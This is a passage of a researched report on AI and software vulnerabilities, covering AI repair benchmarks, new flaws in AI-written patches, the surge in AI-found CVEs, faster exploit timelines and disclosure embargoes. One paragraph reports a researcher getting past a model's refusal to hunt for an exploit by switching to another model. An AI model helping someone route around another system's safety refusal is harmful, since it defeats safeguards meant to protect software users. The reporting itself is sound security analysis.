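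Shared checks also make better rules possible. If a project has one approved function for opening files, a rule can flag any code that opens a file without it, so nobody has to guess from variable names.

Some flaws have no pattern in the code that a scanning rule can detect. For example, a list of forbidden folders looks the same whether or not it is complete. ClawAudit's recall on such flaws was only 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. A list of permitted values is a better remedy for these flaws than scanning.

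### Can AI agents write the repairs?

Ma and colleagues tested five repair programs, each with four language models, on the flaws in LiLCVE. Each of the 20 combinations received a description of the flaw but no hints about how to repair it. A patch counted as successful if the program still built, no security test broke it, and it passed every test of normal functions.

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws and 36.6% of the ordinary flaws in AI software. The 10.8% gap reported in the study is in percentage points. In relative terms, the repair rate was about 30% lower for model-dependent flaws.

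The study also reports a gap of 15.5 points between model-dependent flaws and "conventional software vulnerabilities". That figure appears to come from averaging seven published benchmark scores. Six of them are from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues mostly unrelated to security, so the gap is weak evidence about whether model-dependent flaws are harder to repair than conventional vulnerabilities.

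The 10.8-point gap is better evidence, but other differences between the flaws may explain part of it. When the researchers adjusted for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, the odds of a successful repair were still about 40% to 44% lower for model-dependent flaws. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were only 22% lower, and the researchers gave no confidence interval for that result. The correct patches for model-dependent flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the other flaws.

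The totals from the study's tables show what happened in all 772 attempts on model-dependent flaws:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 201 | 26.0% |
| Kept normal functions working but left an attack open | 219 | 28.4% |
| Blocked the attacks but broke a normal function | 120 | 15.5% |
| Failed in another way | 130 | 16.8% |
| Produced no patch | 102 | 13.2% |

Of the 670 generated patches, including the successful ones, 339 (51%) passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. The share is 72.3% according to the study, but that figure fits the smaller group of 469 failed attempts that produced a patch.

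The 219 patches that left an attack open are the most dangerous group. A project that ran only its normal tests would have accepted them, and its users would have believed the flaw was gone.

The choice of model made a large difference. The repair program OpenHands fixed 22 of the 41 model-dependent flaws with GPT-5.2-Codex but only three with the much older GPT-4o. Newer models probably do better still. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a different benchmark of real CVEs on which three newer models fixed between 80% and 84%. Because the two sets of flaws differ, the actual improvement is likely to be smaller than the gap between these figures.

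### New flaws in AI-written patches

A patch can fix the reported problem but add a new vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such cases among patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues from SWE-bench. They ran three static analysis tools on the files before and after each patch and kept only the new alarms. If at least two tools raised new alarms in the same file, one of the researchers checked each alarm by hand.

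Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly six per 1,000 issues, while the human developers who had fixed the same issues introduced 12, or roughly 0.6 per 1,000. A maintainer could accept many of the model's patches without seeing a problem, so occasional spot checks are a poor safeguard.

A newer and smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, did much better. On the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set, it introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two. Those counts are too small to tell whether the model and the developers differ.

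The researchers also examined published patches from four repair agents, and all four introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands introduced the most, with 44, but these came from only 11 issues, and three of those issues accounted for 35. The vulnerability count therefore makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Where the study names the model, the agents ran on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025.

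The counts leave out flaws that static analysis can't detect, so the true numbers could be higher. But the researchers judged the patches before any human review, which would have caught some of the flaws.

New vulnerabilities were more common in patches that changed several files. Most of those in Llama's patches arose when the bug report lacked a code example, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the problem. Maintainers can use these signs to choose which patches to review most closely. They can also ask for the missing information before giving the bug report to an agent.

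### More reports without faster fixes

AI has already changed the number of flaws people find. Lbath and colleagues compared ten years of public records in a November 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records from January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
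| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 in 2025 | 2,290 by October |
| Median time from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days a year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days a year since 2022 | Within the same range |

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to software vendors. In each quarter of 2026, less than 3% of records named an AI system, but most records don't mention any tool, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

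The quality of AI-generated reports has also improved. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received. By October 2026, curl's lead developer said the project was receiving many good ones. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

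Maintainers have not been able to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to outside projects, and by November the projects had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first. Google's Big Sleep project sent only 87 reports, and maintainers fixed 82. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes differ in the age and severity of the flaws they report, so careful selection may not fully explain the differences in fix rates.

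Developers get better results when they scan their own code, because the people who find the flaws can also fix them. Three vendors that did this shipped many times more fixes than before. Lbath and colleagues recommend that outside researchers report only confirmed flaws and propose a fix for each. They also advise funders to spend more on reviewing and repairing code than on finding more flaws.

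### Are attacks coming sooner?

In demonstrations, AI can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browser engines within hours of receiving the public patches. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out.

Public records don't yet show a matching change in real attacks. Each year from 2022 to 2026, 24% to 30% of the exploited flaws in the sample entered CISA's catalog on or before the day their CVE record appeared, with no clear trend. Public exploit code also appeared no earlier than in previous years.

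CISA's listing date is a rough measure, however, because it can lag months behind other sources, so the catalog could easily miss a change from days to hours. By contrast, the security company Mandiant reports that the average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

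Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady records. Defenders may be coping with more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using these systems on a large scale. The records are consistent with both, so developers can't safely assume they have as much time as before.

### Can an embargo still protect users?

Under an embargo, everyone who knows about a flaw keeps the details private until a fix is ready, commonly for up to 90 days. This protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite one older estimate that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year.

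Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that AI agents have made this assumption unsafe. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, where a code change or discussion can hint at a flaw before the project announces it. An agent can then search the surrounding code for the flaw. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy says his own agents found a working attack when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He says he could have used the attack well before the public patch, and concludes that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough".

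Willison (2026) adds, citing Madhavapeddy's account, that a website began receiving probes for a path traversal flaw within about ten minutes, which suggests that automated programs watch public code for clues. In the same account, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused to look for the attack, which shows that one model's refusal offers little protection if another will comply.

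This is one expert's experience with a flaw he already knew something about, so it doesn't show how often attackers succeed with only a vague hint. The probes show that someone was looking for the flaw, but not that they got in.

A later case involving PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other websites, supports the argument. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline of the security company Wiz, which used AI models to find the first flaw on 19 August and reported its findings five days later. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports on 21 September, and patched versions came out on 21 October, so nearly half of the 58 days between report and patch passed before the acknowledgement. Lbath and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same case, write that three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

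Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He said about three quarters contained something worth examining, although the affected configurations were increasingly unlikely. He had considered putting fixes straight into the public code, because keeping a dozen of them on separate branches until the next release made conflicts likely. However, this would let attackers see each fix before most users could install it.

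Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. This is plausible, since someone else with a similar model may find the same bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has suggested handling minor flaws in the open and keeping only serious ones secret.

Abandoning embargoes altogether would also harm users, because attackers could act before a stable fix exists, as they did with Langflow's public flows. Madhavapeddy's answer is to patch and release faster, according to the summary in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

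For an agent framework, a workable compromise is a short embargo that ends with everything ready at once:

1. Acknowledge the report quickly and confirm the flaw.
2. Write the fix and its tests in a private copy of the code, and search for the same mistake elsewhere.
3. Build and test the finished packages and container images before publishing any of the changes.
4. Publish the code, the release and the advisory together, with a temporary protection for people who can't update immediately.
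5. If clues or attacks appear early, publish the temporary protection at once and bring the release forward.

A good regression test for a security flaw describes the attack almost completely, so maintainers can run these tests privately and add them to the public code a few days after the fix is released. A longer delay adds little protection, because the fix shows where the flaw was, and contributors need the tests to avoid reintroducing the flaw.
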